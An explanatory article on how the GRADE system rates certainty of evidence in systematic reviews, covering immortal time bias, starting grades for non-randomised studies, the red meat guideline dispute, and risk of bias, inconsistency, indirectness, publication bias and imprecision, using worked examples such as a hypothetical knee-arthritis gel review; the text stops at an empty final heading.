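Suppose 1,000 people receive a cancer diagnosis, and surgeons schedule 500 of them for an operation six months later. The operation has no effect on survival. In each group of 500, 100 people die in the first six months and another 100 in the next six, so the true risk of death over the year is 40% with or without surgery.

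Now suppose a researcher sorts the patients by whether they had the operation. The 100 people who died while waiting for it count as "no surgery".

| Group | People | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| No surgery | 600 | 300 | 50% |

The useless operation appears to halve the risk of death because patients had to survive six months to be included in the surgery group, and the researcher credited the operation with that survival.

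Assessors check for this problem by asking whether anyone could have told the groups apart when follow-up began. If not, they ask whether nearly all the deaths happened after the groups could be told apart, and whether the analysis dealt with the problem some other way. The answer to all three questions here is "no".

One remedy is to start counting at six months, when 400 people in each group are still alive. Over the next six months, 100 in each group die, and the false benefit disappears. But this leaves out all the early deaths, so assessors have to consider the bias that might cause in the domain on selection of participants.

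### Starting ROBINS-I evidence at high

Non-randomised evidence usually starts at low because of the risk of confounding and selection bias, but reviewers who use ROBINS-I may start it at high. They judge those problems directly, against the standard of a randomised trial, so starting at low would penalise the evidence twice. According to Murad and colleagues, reviewers who start at high usually rate down by at least two levels, which brings the evidence back to low. Guyatt and colleagues agree that both starting points should lead to the same final grade.

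*GRADE guidance 24 optimizing the integration of randomized and non-randomized studies* (Cuello-Garcia, Santesso and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of vitamin D taken during pregnancy to prevent asthma or wheezing in children. Six non-randomised studies gave an odds ratio of 0.76, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.84. Their evidence started at high and fell two levels to low because of possible residual confounding and the way the studies selected participants. All six reported a dose-response gradient, but the reviewers didn't raise the grade for it, because confounding could have caused it too. The only trial, with results for 158 children, also ended at low because it was far too small.

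In principle, an exceptionally good non-randomised study that starts at high could keep that grade without showing a large effect, but Cuello-Garcia and colleagues had not found an example. So far, the main practical benefit of starting at high is that reviewers have to state which problems lowered the evidence by two levels.

### Does the low start undervalue observational research?

Researchers can't randomise people to decades of a particular diet, and many public health programmes are just as hard to test in a trial, so evidence on these questions nearly always starts at low. The rule also gives strong non-randomised designs the same starting grade as weak ones. *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews*, a guide to using GRADE in global health, contrasts a cross-sectional study, which looks at people at a single moment, with a controlled interrupted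 time series, which tracks an outcome before and after a change and compares it with a place without that change. The second gives much better evidence of cause and effect. ROBINS-I partly solves this problem, but it takes a lot of time and expertise, and review teams often misapply it.

The best-known dispute over this began in October 2019, when NutriRECS published the guideline *Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption*. The panel suggested that adults continue eating red and processed meat at their current levels, which it called a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. Part of that evidence came from 23 cohort studies. MDedge's *Panel releases guidelines for red meat, processed meat consumption* reported that these studies pointed to a very small reduction in risk from eating less meat, with low to very low certainty.

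Nutrition researchers at Harvard objected strongly. *New “guidelines” say continue red meat consumption habits, but recommendations contradict evidence*, published by The Nutrition Source at Harvard's school of public health, cited a large body of research linking higher consumption to type 2 diabetes, heart disease, some cancers and early death. However, Frank Hu, who chaired the school's nutrition department, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the new reviews "just confirmed previous findings". The two sides disagreed less about the data than about how far to trust it and what to advise.

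Under GRADE's standard wording, low-certainty evidence of a benefit means that eating less meat *may* reduce the risk of cancer, diabetes or heart disease. Bradley Johnston, the guideline's lead author, overstated what a low grade means when he told reporters that "we cannot say with any certainty" that eating less meat prevents these diseases.

The low grade also didn't determine the recommendation. A panel could accept the same grades and suggest eating less meat, if it thought most people would give up some meat for a small and uncertain benefit. The NutriRECS panel considered a review of people's values and preferences about meat, but left out animal welfare and the environment. CBS News quoted Christopher Gardner, a nutrition scientist at Stanford, asking why anyone would issue a weak recommendation about meat.

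Critics of the guideline could cite a dose-response gradient between red meat and heart disease as a reason to rate up. Murad and colleagues advise against this because people who eat a lot of red meat differ in many other dietary habits, and it is hard to tell which one is responsible. Their argument is reasonable, but it isn't independent of the dispute, because Dena Zeraatkar and Gordon Guyatt, who helped write that guidance, had also worked on the 2019 review of the cohort studies.

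### How often do the two kinds of study agree?

Starting non-randomised studies two levels lower than trials would be harder to justify if both usually gave the same answers. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, covers 47 reviews that compared the two, with 2,869 trials and 3,924 observational studies between them. In the 34 reviews with usable data, the ratio of the effect found in trials to the effect found in observational studies averaged 1.08 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). At that ratio, if observational studies gave a risk ratio of 0.75, trials would typically give about 0.81. For drugs alone the ratio was 1.12. In 23 of the 34 reviews, the two kinds of study agreed on average.

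Toews and colleagues graded their finding as low certainty because most of the reviews had an unclear or high risk of bias and their results varied widely.

An average near 1 can also result from large errors that cancel out. If half of all observational studies greatly exaggerated a benefit and the other half understated it just as much, the average would still be near 1 even though every study was wrong. Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues tested for this in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (2024) by separating the two kinds of study in 346 drug meta-analyses that had combined them. They again found no clear average difference (ratio 0.95, interval 0.89 to 1.02), but in 130 of the meta-analyses (37.6%), the two kinds of study led to different statistical conclusions about the drug.

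That figure exaggerates the conflict, because a smaller set of studies can miss an effect that a larger set detects. The estimates differed by more than chance would explain in 54 meta-analyses (15.6%). Non-randomised studies overestimated some effects and underestimated others, so readers can't correct for the problem by reducing every estimate slightly.

These results support a lower starting grade for non-randomised studies, because someone relying on such studies of one drug can't easily tell whether it is among the exceptions. They don't show that the penalty should be two levels instead of one. The two-level penalty is a convention that nobody has derived from data on how often the studies are wrong.

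GRADE's developers have responded mainly by giving non-randomised evidence a clearer role alongside trials. Cuello-Garcia and colleagues advise reviewers to rely on trials alone for an outcome if the trials provide high-certainty evidence, and to look for non-randomised studies if the trials provide only low or very low certainty. Those studies can include people whom the trials excluded, or detect rare and long-term harms that trials are too small or too short to pick up.

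The newer *GRADE Guidance 44*, by Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues, advises reviewers to grade the two bodies of evidence separately, check whether their estimates agree, and compare the reasons for their grades before deciding whether to use one or both. In the vitamin D case, the reasons differ because the trial was too small, whereas the other studies were open to confounding. The trial's risk ratio was 1.12, in the direction of harm, but its interval ran from 0.50 to 2.54, so the result is compatible with the benefit in the non-randomised studies but too imprecise to support it strongly.

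## How does GRADE grade a whole body of evidence?

Reviewers using GRADE work through five steps for each outcome:

1. Fix the question by specifying the population, intervention, comparison and outcome, known together as the PICO.
2. Find the studies and pool their results.
3. Take the starting grade from the type of study, which is high for randomised trials.
4. Go through the five GRADE domains and decide whether any of them is a reason to rate down.
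5. Record the grade and the reasons for it in a summary-of-findings table.

Suppose a review team wants to know whether a new gel reduces pain in adults with knee arthritis, compared with no active treatment. The outcome is pain after three months, scored from 0 to 10. The team finds five randomised trials. Some gave the control group a placebo gel, and the others gave it nothing. Because everyone in the trials without a placebo knew who had the gel, the team rates the pain results from those trials at high risk of bias.

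| Trial | People | Weight in pooled result | Reduction in pain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 30% | 1.3 points (1.0 to 1.6) |
| B | 750 | 25% | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |
| C | 600 | 20% | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |
| D | 450 | 15% | 1.4 (0.9 to 1.9) |
| E | 300 | 10% | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.0) |
| All | 3,000 | 100% | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.4) |

The evidence starts at high. Whether it stays there depends first on which of the trials had no placebo.

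### Risk of bias

In Core GRADE, reviewers first label each study as low or high risk of bias overall. There is no middle category, so a team using RoB 2 must decide whether results with "some concerns" count as low or high. Thresholds vary between teams. Guyatt and colleagues describe one team reviewing red meat that rated a study high risk if two of seven items were high risk, and another reviewing antipsychotics and fractures that required three of eight. Guyatt's group considers a threshold of one or two items reasonable and a higher one questionable, but doubts anyone will ever settle the question, because nobody knows how often a flaw causes actual bias.

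The next step is to add up the weight of the high-risk studies. Guyatt and colleagues offer two cut-offs for when these studies "dominate" the evidence: more than 65% of the weight, or 55% or more. The gel team chose the 65% cut-off before it saw any results. Here is what it would do in three versions of the review.

| Trials without a placebo | Their weight | Reduction in those trials | Reduction in the other trials | Decision |
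|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 70% | 1.2 points | 1.1 points | Use all five, rate down |
| C and E | 30% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points | Use all five, don't rate down |
| A and B | 55% | 2.0 points | 0.7 points | Use only C, D and E, don't rate down |

**If high-risk trials carry 70% of the weight**, the team pools all the trials and rates the evidence down one level because the high-risk trials dominate the result. A review of ways to get young children to eat vegetables did the same when 10 of its 15 trials, with 69% of the weight, were at high risk.

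Before rating down, reviewers should check which way the bias would push the result. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of unblinded trials of primaquine, a malaria drug. Doctors who know a patient is taking an extra drug are more likely to blame it for symptoms, which would exaggerate its side effects. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers had no reason to rate down. This exception doesn't apply to the gel, because people who know they are using it will probably report less pain.

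**High-risk trials have 30% of the weight, and their results are similar to the rest.** The two groups' results differ by only 0.1 points. The team infers that the lack of a placebo caused little bias, so it uses all five trials and does not change the grade.

This inference is weak when the estimates are imprecise. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, the low-risk trials found that babies reached full feeds 4.2 days sooner and the high-risk trials 3.5 days sooner, so the reviewers did not rate down for risk of bias. But the trials included only 285 babies in total, and both confidence intervals ran from about nine days sooner to at least one day later. Estimates this imprecise could agree even if one group of trials were quite badly biased.

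The high-risk and low-risk gel trials agree equally well in the 70% version, but the evidence is still downgraded one level. The usual justification is that there is too little sound evidence to check the rest against. In one review of gum disease, for example, the only low-risk trial had 28 patients. The gel team could fairly object, because its two sound trials include 900 people and by themselves show a reduction of 1.1 points (0.8 to 1.5). The cut-off is based on share of the weight, so it doesn't reflect the amount of sound evidence.

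**High-risk trials carry 55% of the weight and show a much larger effect.** The low-risk trials carry the other 45%, which is enough to rely on alone, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 1.3 points. The team therefore discards trials A and B and reports a reduction of 0.7 points (0.4 to 0.9), without rating down. Similarly, reviewers of steroids for pneumonia used only the low-risk trials, in which steroids shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, compared with 4.4 days in the high-risk trials.

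If the gel team had chosen the 55% cut-off, the high-risk trials would have counted as dominant, and the team would have pooled all five trials and reported a reduction of 1.4 points with a lower grade. Both cut-offs are acceptable, but one gives twice the reported effect of the other, which is a good reason to choose between them before seeing the data.

### Inconsistency

Inconsistency is unexplained variation in results between studies. Differences in the studies themselves, such as country or dose, don't count (*GRADE guidance 36*). If trials that differ in these ways get similar results, the finding applies more widely, so *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking broad questions. Reviewers compare relative effects for outcomes such as death, and differences in score for outcomes measured on a scale, such as pain.

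Reviewers judge inconsistency mostly by eye, using a forest plot, a chart that shows each study's estimate and confidence interval. They look at how far apart the estimates are and how much the intervals overlap. Guyatt and colleagues give an invented example of two sets of four trials with almost the same pooled risk ratio, 0.73 and 0.74. In the first set, every trial's risk ratio is between 0.71 and 0.76. In the second, two trials show the treatment more than halving the risk, two show it raising the risk by about a fifth, and the intervals of the two pairs don't overlap. Reviewers should lower the certainty rating by one level for the second set but not the first.

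Reviewers also report I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of studies, and Q measures how far their results are from the pooled result. To calculate Q, reviewers divide each study's distance from the pooled result by that study's standard error, square it, and add up the squares. If the formula gives a negative number, I² is 0%. For the results in the first table, Q is 3.7 and k − 1 is 4, so I² is 0%. If trials A and B show the much larger effect, Q is 53 and I² is 92%.

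I² is easy to misread because it depends on the size of the studies. If each trial in the first table had ten times as many people and got the same result, I² would jump from 0% to 89%, even though the trials' results would still differ by at most 0.4 points. Guyatt and colleagues therefore give no firm cut-offs, saying only that inconsistency is seldom serious when I² is below 30% and that the case for rating down gets stronger above that.

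Variation also matters less if it doesn't change the answer. Guyatt and colleagues describe 13 trials of anaesthetic injections around the joint after knee replacement, with an I² of 95%. Twelve favoured the injections, so reviewers asking whether the injections reduce pain at all don't need to rate down. Reviewers asking whether the injections reduce pain by at least 10 points out of 100 should rate down, because eight trials reach that threshold and five don't.

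A prediction interval shows the same variation in the units of the outcome. It estimates the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall:

prediction interval = average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of studies shrinks. When trials A and B show the larger effect, a model that allows for varying effects gives an average reduction of 1.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.9. The prediction interval runs from a reduction of 3.8 points to an *increase* of 1.3. The gel helps on average, but these data can't rule out a setting where it makes pain worse. Part of that width comes from having only five trials, which puts t at 3.18.

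Core GRADE has no rule for prediction intervals, and reviewers use them in different ways. The protocol for *Nurse-Led and Nurse-Involved Antimicrobial Stewardship in Hospitals and Primary Care* puts them under inconsistency, while *Association Between Arterial Hypertension and Periodontitis* puts them under imprecision.

### Explaining inconsistency with subgroups

If results vary substantially across studies, reviewers check whether some difference between patients or treatments explains it. They should have written down their hypotheses in advance, ideally no more than three, and predicted which group would benefit more. Most apparent subgroup effects are spurious, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims one. A claim is more credible if chance is an unlikely explanation, the reviewers tested few hypotheses, and the comparison is between patients in the same trial.

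The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives a fairly convincing example of a treatment effect that differs between groups of patients. In three trials of higher air pressure for 2,299 patients on ventilators, the risk ratio for death was 0.90 in patients with severe lung disease and 1.37 in those with mild disease, and the difference appeared within the trials. The evidence is weaker for beta blockers in heart failure, where trials in which the drugs slowed the heart more also found a larger reduction in deaths (p = 0.006). The reviewers had tested 12 hypotheses and could only compare one trial with another. Guyatt and colleagues still rated this claim as moderately credible, using a checklist called ICEMAN.

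If a difference between subgroups is at least moderately credible, reviewers report and grade each subgroup separately. Otherwise they report one result for everyone and lower its grade, almost never by more than one level.

### Indirectness

Indirectness is a mismatch between the question the reviewers asked and the question the studies answered. Reviewers compare the two PICOs element by element and ask whether each difference would probably change the size of the effect. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) says that it usually wouldn't. Relative effects seldom differ between old and young people or between men and women, so reviewers shouldn't rate down just because the trial participants were ten years younger than the patients in the reviewers' question.

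If the gel trials had included both older and younger people, the team could test whether age matters and would assess any difference under inconsistency. If the trials had included only younger people, the team would have to argue from biology or from similar treatments and would assess any doubt under indirectness.

Some mismatches are serious:

- **Population:** Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. The omicron variants then changed the protein those drugs attach to. The World Health Organization's panel treated the old trials as very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs.
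- **Intervention:** A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden invited people to have a colonoscopy. The invitation reduced colorectal cancer by 18%, but many people never went. An analysis of Norwegians who did go estimated a 45% reduction, with a higher risk of bias. For a person deciding whether to have the test, the 18% is indirect evidence.
- **Comparison:** In seven of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, researchers began enrolling patients into a control group after another trial had shown that a better treatment existed. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven.
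- **Outcome:** Trials often measure a surrogate, a laboratory result that stands in for what patients care about. Reviewers might rate down one level for using bone density to predict fractures, and two for using calcium and phosphate levels, which have a much looser connection to fractures.

Indirect evidence can be the best available. One team wanted to know whether mechanical heart valves, which require blood thinners, cause more bleeding in dialysis patients than valves made from animal tissue. The direct studies provided very low-certainty evidence. Five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients showed that it roughly tripled bleeding. The team rated this evidence down because the population was different, but still had moderate certainty in it.

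### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when studies go unpublished because of what they found. US regulators judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers who relied on journals would have seen 48 trials that appeared positive and three that did not.

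Most reviewers don't have the regulator's files, so they look for indirect signs of missing studies. One way is to draw a funnel plot, a chart that shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies should cluster near the top and small ones should scatter widely and evenly below, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the base is empty.

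The empty side of the plot has other possible explanations. Small studies may be more biased, or they may deliver the treatment more carefully and get better results. Reading the plot is subjective, and the statistical tests for asymmetry produce false alarms and misses. Guyatt and colleagues advise using those tests only with at least ten studies, and the gel has fewer.

Reviewers should also be suspicious if all the studies are small and companies paid for most or all of them. A review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids found large benefits in 11 industry-funded trials, each with 40 to 234 participants. Guyatt and colleagues would consider rating down here even without evidence that any trials are missing. Reviewers should rate down if they know of unpublished trials large enough to change the result.

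Because the evidence for publication bias is so indirect, reviewers rate it as either "undetected", which leaves the grade unchanged, or "strongly suspected", which lowers it. They usually choose "undetected", but studies may still be missing.

### The final grade

In the version of the gel review where high-risk trials carry 70% of the weight, the team has already rated down for risk of bias. The trials' results are similar and their confidence intervals overlap. The trials studied the right patients, treatment and outcome. Public funders paid for most of them, and the team knows of no unpublished trials. The pooled interval is narrow and 3,000 people is plenty, so the team doesn't rate down for imprecision either. The grade falls one level, from high to moderate.

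The team then fills in a summary-of-findings table, with one row for each important outcome. Cochrane allows at most seven.

| Outcome | People (trials) | Average pain without gel | Difference with gel (95% CI) | Certainty | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at 3 months, 0 to 10 | 3,000 (5) | 5.0 | 1.2 lower (1.0 to 1.4 lower) | Moderate¹ | The gel probably reduces pain |

¹ Rated down one level for risk of bias: trials without a placebo carry 70% of the weight.

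For an outcome such as death, the table would give the relative and absolute effects. A reader who disagrees about the placebo can use the footnote to work out what the grade would otherwise be. Cochrane's *update on gradepro table* recommends keeping each explanation to about two printed lines.

### Why reviewers don't simply add up the domains

Some reviewers set the GRADE rating by counting the domains in which the evidence falls short. *Adding Manual Therapy to a Respiratory-Rehabilitation Program in Patients with Respiratory Disorders* rated evidence as moderate if it failed one domain, low if it failed two and very low if it failed three. This method is quick and easy to reproduce, but it gives a minor failure the same weight as a severe one.

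Schünemann and colleagues call the domains "additive", meaning that one level lost for bias and another for indirectness add up to two. But they say that GRADE is not a quantitative system, because each domain is a continuum and reviewers have to decide where on it a problem becomes serious enough to lower the rating by a level.

This matters most for borderline problems. Suppose, in the version where high-risk trials carry 30% of the weight, that most participants had milder arthritis than the patients the team has in mind. Suppose also that the manufacturer paid for three of the five trials. The team might think that neither problem is serious enough to rate down for, so the evidence would stay at high if it counted them separately. But a team with both doubts may not feel highly certain, and it can rate down once for the two together. Schünemann and colleagues advise naming one or two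 domains as the reason and explaining in a footnote that the others were borderline. They accept that another team could give the evidence the benefit of the doubt and keep it at high.

The same reasoning can stop a grade from falling too far. In Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions*, Guyatt describes a result that he would normally rate down two levels for imprecision. If it had already lost a level in another domain, he might take off only one for imprecision, because "low" could describe the evidence more fairly than "very low". He says that ratings should reflect raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", and that raters have applied GRADE wrongly if a rating seems too high to them.

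That is sensible protection against absurd results, but a reviewer who adjusts the domains until they produce the expected grade is no longer using them to test that expectation. Two reviewers who agree about every trial can also end up with different grades, and only their footnotes will show why.

### Counting one flaw twice

A single flaw can show up in more than one domain, and reviewers who don't notice will lower the grade twice for it. I² for all five gel trials is 92% because the two without a placebo show a much larger effect than the others. The team has already dealt with this disagreement by discarding those two trials. The remaining three agree, with an I² of 0%, so the team has no reason to rate down for inconsistency.

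Reviewers can also count poor adherence twice. If they want to estimate the effect of adhering to treatment, they may rate a trial at high risk of bias because many participants stopped treatment, then rate down again for indirectness because the trial didn't test the treatment as intended. Guyatt and colleagues warn that several risk-of-bias tools contain items that belong under indirectness or imprecision in Core GRADE.

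GRADE guides sometimes disagree on how to classify a flaw. Schünemann and colleagues describe a review of testosterone for erection problems in which the largest of four trials reported its result only as "not significant", so the reviewers couldn't pool it. The other three showed a benefit of 1.3 standard deviations. In a scenario where the reviewers obtained the missing data, the benefit fell to 0.8. Schünemann and colleagues treat the missing result as a risk-of-bias problem. Core GRADE treats it as publication bias, and counts selective reporting as risk of bias only when researchers picked the most flattering of several results. A team using both guides could easily mark the evidence down twice for the same flaw.

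Reviewers can avoid counting a flaw twice by assigning it to one domain and saying so in the footnotes. One event can still lower the rating by two levels if it causes two separate problems. If half the participants drop out, the remaining half may be unrepresentative and also too few, and fixing either problem would leave the other.

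## How does statistical precision affect the grade?

Reviewers judge imprecision by comparing the confidence interval with a threshold, so they must first decide which claim they are grading. In the gel review, the interval from 1.0 to 1.4 points is narrow enough to establish that the gel reduces pain, but if the smallest reduction patients care about is 1.1 points, it is too wide to establish that the reduction is big enough to matter to them.

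### Choosing the claim

GRADE originally defined certainty as confidence in the point estimate, the single best estimate of the effect. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) redefined it as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range, because decisions seldom depend on the exact size of an effect. Suppose a patient will accept a blood thinner's bleeding risk only if the drug lowers the risk of stroke by at least 2 percentage points. That patient would make the same decision whether the true reduction was 2.1 points or 3.

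Reviewers using Core GRADE choose one of two thresholds, either no effect (the null) or the minimal important difference (MID), which is the smallest change in an outcome that patients would regard as important. The position of the point estimate relative to that threshold then determines the claim.

| Threshold | Position of the point estimate | Claim to grade |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Clearly on one side | The treatment has a benefit (or a harm) |
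| No effect | Very close to no effect | The treatment has little or no effect |
| MID | Beyond the MID | The treatment has an important benefit (or harm) |
| MID | Short of the MID | The treatment has little or no effect |

There is one MID for benefit and another for harm, and "little or no effect" covers the range between them. Researchers have estimated MIDs for many patient-reported outcomes, such as pain. For other outcomes, reviewers may have to estimate the MID themselves from the literature or clinical experience. Evidence about what patients value is scarce, so some reviewers prefer to use no effect as the threshold and leave the value judgement to guideline panels, which usually consult more people.

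### Rating down once or twice

If the interval crosses the chosen threshold, reviewers rate down at least one level. They usually rate down two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. If it crosses no threshold, they do not rate down unless the effect is suspiciously large.

Guyatt and colleagues apply these rules to a review of corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, for pneumonia that patients caught outside hospital. The drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the evidence has no other problems, the grade depends on the threshold:

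| Threshold | Does the interval cross it? | Grade | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No | High | Corticosteroids reduce deaths |
| MID of 5 deaths per 1,000 | No | High | Corticosteroids reduce deaths by an important amount |
| MID of 10 deaths per 1,000 | Yes | Moderate | Corticosteroids likely reduce deaths by an important amount |

The true benefit could plausibly be as small as 6 fewer deaths per 1,000. The last two grades differ only because one team would consider a benefit of that size important and the other wouldn't, and no further analysis of the trials could resolve that disagreement.

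Their other example compares a reduced dose of corticosteroids with the standard dose for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The reduced dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval runs from 60 fewer to 36 more. With an MID of 10 per 1,000, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so the evidence falls two levels, to low.

The choice of threshold makes no difference here. *GRADE Guidance 34* (Zeng, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2022) grades the same result using no effect as the threshold and also rates down twice, because 36 extra deaths per 1,000 would be an important harm. The threshold matters most when an interval is moderately wide, as in the pneumonia review.

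Reviewers who can't decide whether to rate down by one level or two can compare the standard wording for each grade. Rating down once would mean telling patients that the reduced dose "likely" lowers deaths, even though it might cause 36 more per 1,000. Guyatt and colleagues think "may" is more honest, so they rate down twice. The grade usually determines the wording, but here the wording determines the grade, which makes the decision partly a matter of taste. In an answer published by Clarity Research, Guyatt considers a risk ratio for death of 0.88 (0.75 to 1.13) from two large trials. He is inclined to rate down twice because he is reluctant to say "probably" when a 13% increase in deaths is possible, but he calls this an intuitive judgement.

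Small differences between intervals can therefore change a grade. Zeng and colleagues describe two analyses of corticosteroids for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using an MID of 5 deaths per 1,000. One found 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 (41 fewer to 0 fewer). They rate this evidence down once because the interval extends only a little past the MID and includes no increase in deaths. The other, which covered deaths within about a month, found 18 fewer per 1,000 (41 fewer to 8 more). They rate it down twice because 8 extra deaths per 1,000 would be an important harm.

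Reviewers can also rate down two levels when the interval crosses only one threshold. In the same review, corticosteroids led to 5 more strokes per 1,000, with an interval from 3 fewer to 43 more. Because 5 is below the MID of 10, the claim is that the drugs have little or no effect on stroke. The interval crosses only the MID for harm, but Zeng and colleagues consider 43 extra strokes per 1,000 too serious to say that the drugs "likely" have little or no effect. If an interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm, reviewers can rate down three levels, from high to very low.

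### Large effects in small samples

A confidence interval that crosses no threshold can still be falsely reassuring. *GRADE guidelines 6. Rating the quality of evidence* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of beta blockers, a class of heart drug, in 112 people having surgery on their blood vessels. Two of the 59 people who took the drug died or had a heart attack, compared with 18 of the 53 who didn't. The confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.02 to 0.41, so even its least favourable end was a 59% reduction in risk. But if five of those 18 events had happened in the other group, the reduction would have been 52%, which is outside the original interval and no longer statistically significant.

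With so few people, chance can easily put more of the high-risk patients in one group. Early trials also tend to exaggerate benefits, particularly if researchers stop them early because the results look good, as happened here. Meta-analyses of small trials later suggested that beta blockers reduced cardiovascular deaths around surgery, but larger trials refuted this finding.

Reviewers therefore make an extra check when the interval crosses no threshold but the relative effect is implausibly large. For Core GRADE, that means a reduction of more than 40%, and possibly more than 30%. They compare the number of people in the meta-analysis with the optimal information size (OIS), the number that one adequately powered trial would need. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number in each group:

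n = [a × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk in the control group, p₂ is the risk with treatment, and p̄ is their average. The value of a is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value of b is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists.

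Suppose the control risk is 10%. Reviewers don't put the suspiciously large observed effect into the formula. They use a modest relative reduction of 20% or 25%, which is closer to what treatments usually achieve. A 25% reduction makes p₂ 7.5% and p̄ 8.75%:

n = [1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.399]² / 0.025² ≈ 1.25 / 0.000625 ≈ 2,000

The optimal information size (OIS) is about 2,000 people per group, or 4,000 in total. Assuming a 20% reduction raises it to about 3,200 per group, or 6,400 in total. A meta-analysis of 5,000 people would meet the smaller OIS but not the larger one, and Core GRADE allows either.

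Reviewers can sometimes skip calculating the optimal information size (OIS) by dividing the upper end of the confidence interval by the lower end. If the result is at least 3 for a risk ratio, or 2.5 for an odds ratio, they should consider rating down two levels, according to Core GRADE's flowchart. Simulations suggested that intervals this wide come from samples far below the OIS for any reasonable combination of risk and effect. If the result is smaller, reviewers calculate the OIS and rate down one level if the meta-analysis's sample is below it.

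One meta-analysis examined fluoroquinolone antibiotics in people with dangerously low white blood cell counts. The risk ratio for death from infection was 0.38 (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.69), based on 69 deaths among 1,022 patients. In 2011, Guyatt and colleagues put the optimal information size (OIS) at 6,400 patients and said that rating down might be justified. Under the newer rule, reviewers would consider rating down two levels, because the upper limit of the interval is 3.3 times the lower limit.

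For outcomes measured on a scale, reviewers calculate the optimal information size (OIS) from the minimal important difference and the spread of scores, or use a rule of thumb of 800 people in total. Core GRADE suggests considering rating down the certainty of evidence by two levels when the sample is below 30% of the OIS.

These rules can be too harsh when an outcome is rare. A later meta-analysis of beta blockers found that they roughly doubled the risk of stroke around surgery, with 75 strokes among 10,889 patients. At a baseline risk of 1%, the OIS is about 43,600 patients, but the 2011 guidance advises against rating down because randomisation has very probably balanced groups of more than 5,000 people each. It makes this exception when the outcome is very rare and the sample is at least 2,000, "and perhaps 4,000".

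The compression-stockings review gave a high grade to its finding on symptomless deep clots, which had a risk ratio of 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26). Dividing 0.26 by 0.04 gives 6.5, more than twice the cut-off, so reviewers applying the current rule would consider lowering the grade to low. They could instead decide that the trials' 2,637 participants were enough for such a rare outcome and keep the grade at high.

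### When the estimate is close to no effect

Using no effect as the threshold is supposed to spare reviewers from deciding what counts as important. Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues explain in *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null* why it doesn't when the estimate is close to zero. Seven trials with 9,595 patients compared a lower blood-pressure target with the standard one in people with cardiovascular disease. The estimated difference in deaths was zero, with an interval from 10 fewer to 10 more per 1,000.

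Grading the claim that the lower target reduces deaths would be misleading, because the data don't suggest that it does. Reviewers would also be wrong to rate down for imprecision simply because the interval crosses zero. If a treatment has no effect, bigger trials will narrow the interval, but it will usually still include zero, so reviewers would keep rating down the evidence however precise it became.

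To solve this, Zeng and colleagues propose grading the claim that the treatment has little or no effect. Reviewers then rate down only if the interval extends beyond the MID for benefit or harm. With an MID of 5 deaths per 1,000, the blood-pressure interval extends beyond it in both directions, so the evidence drops at least one level and perhaps two, but with an MID of 15 it would not drop at all. Reviewers who chose no effect as the threshold to avoid a value judgement still have to make one when they choose the MID.

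Reviewers don't always need an exact minimal important difference (MID). In 17 trials of corticosteroids for sepsis, the drugs led to 3 more cases of stomach or intestinal bleeding per 1,000 patients (5 fewer to 13 more). If reviewers agree that even 13 more would be unimportant, they can keep the grade unchanged without deciding how many would matter. If the estimate falls within the range of plausible MIDs, Zeng and colleagues let reviewers claim either that the effect is important or that it is unimportant, as long as they explain their choice. This lets reviewers pick a claim after seeing the results, so the protocol should at least warn that the claim may change.

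The approach can also produce high certainty from very little data. Three trials with 122 patients in total compared two kinds of exercise for knee pain. The interval ran from 0.37 points lower to 0.76 points higher on a 10-point scale. Published MIDs range from 1 to 2 points, so Zeng and colleagues would not rate down for imprecision. The OIS check applies only to large effects, so a sample far too small to show that one treatment is much better can be enough to show that two are about equally good.

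### Identical data, different grades

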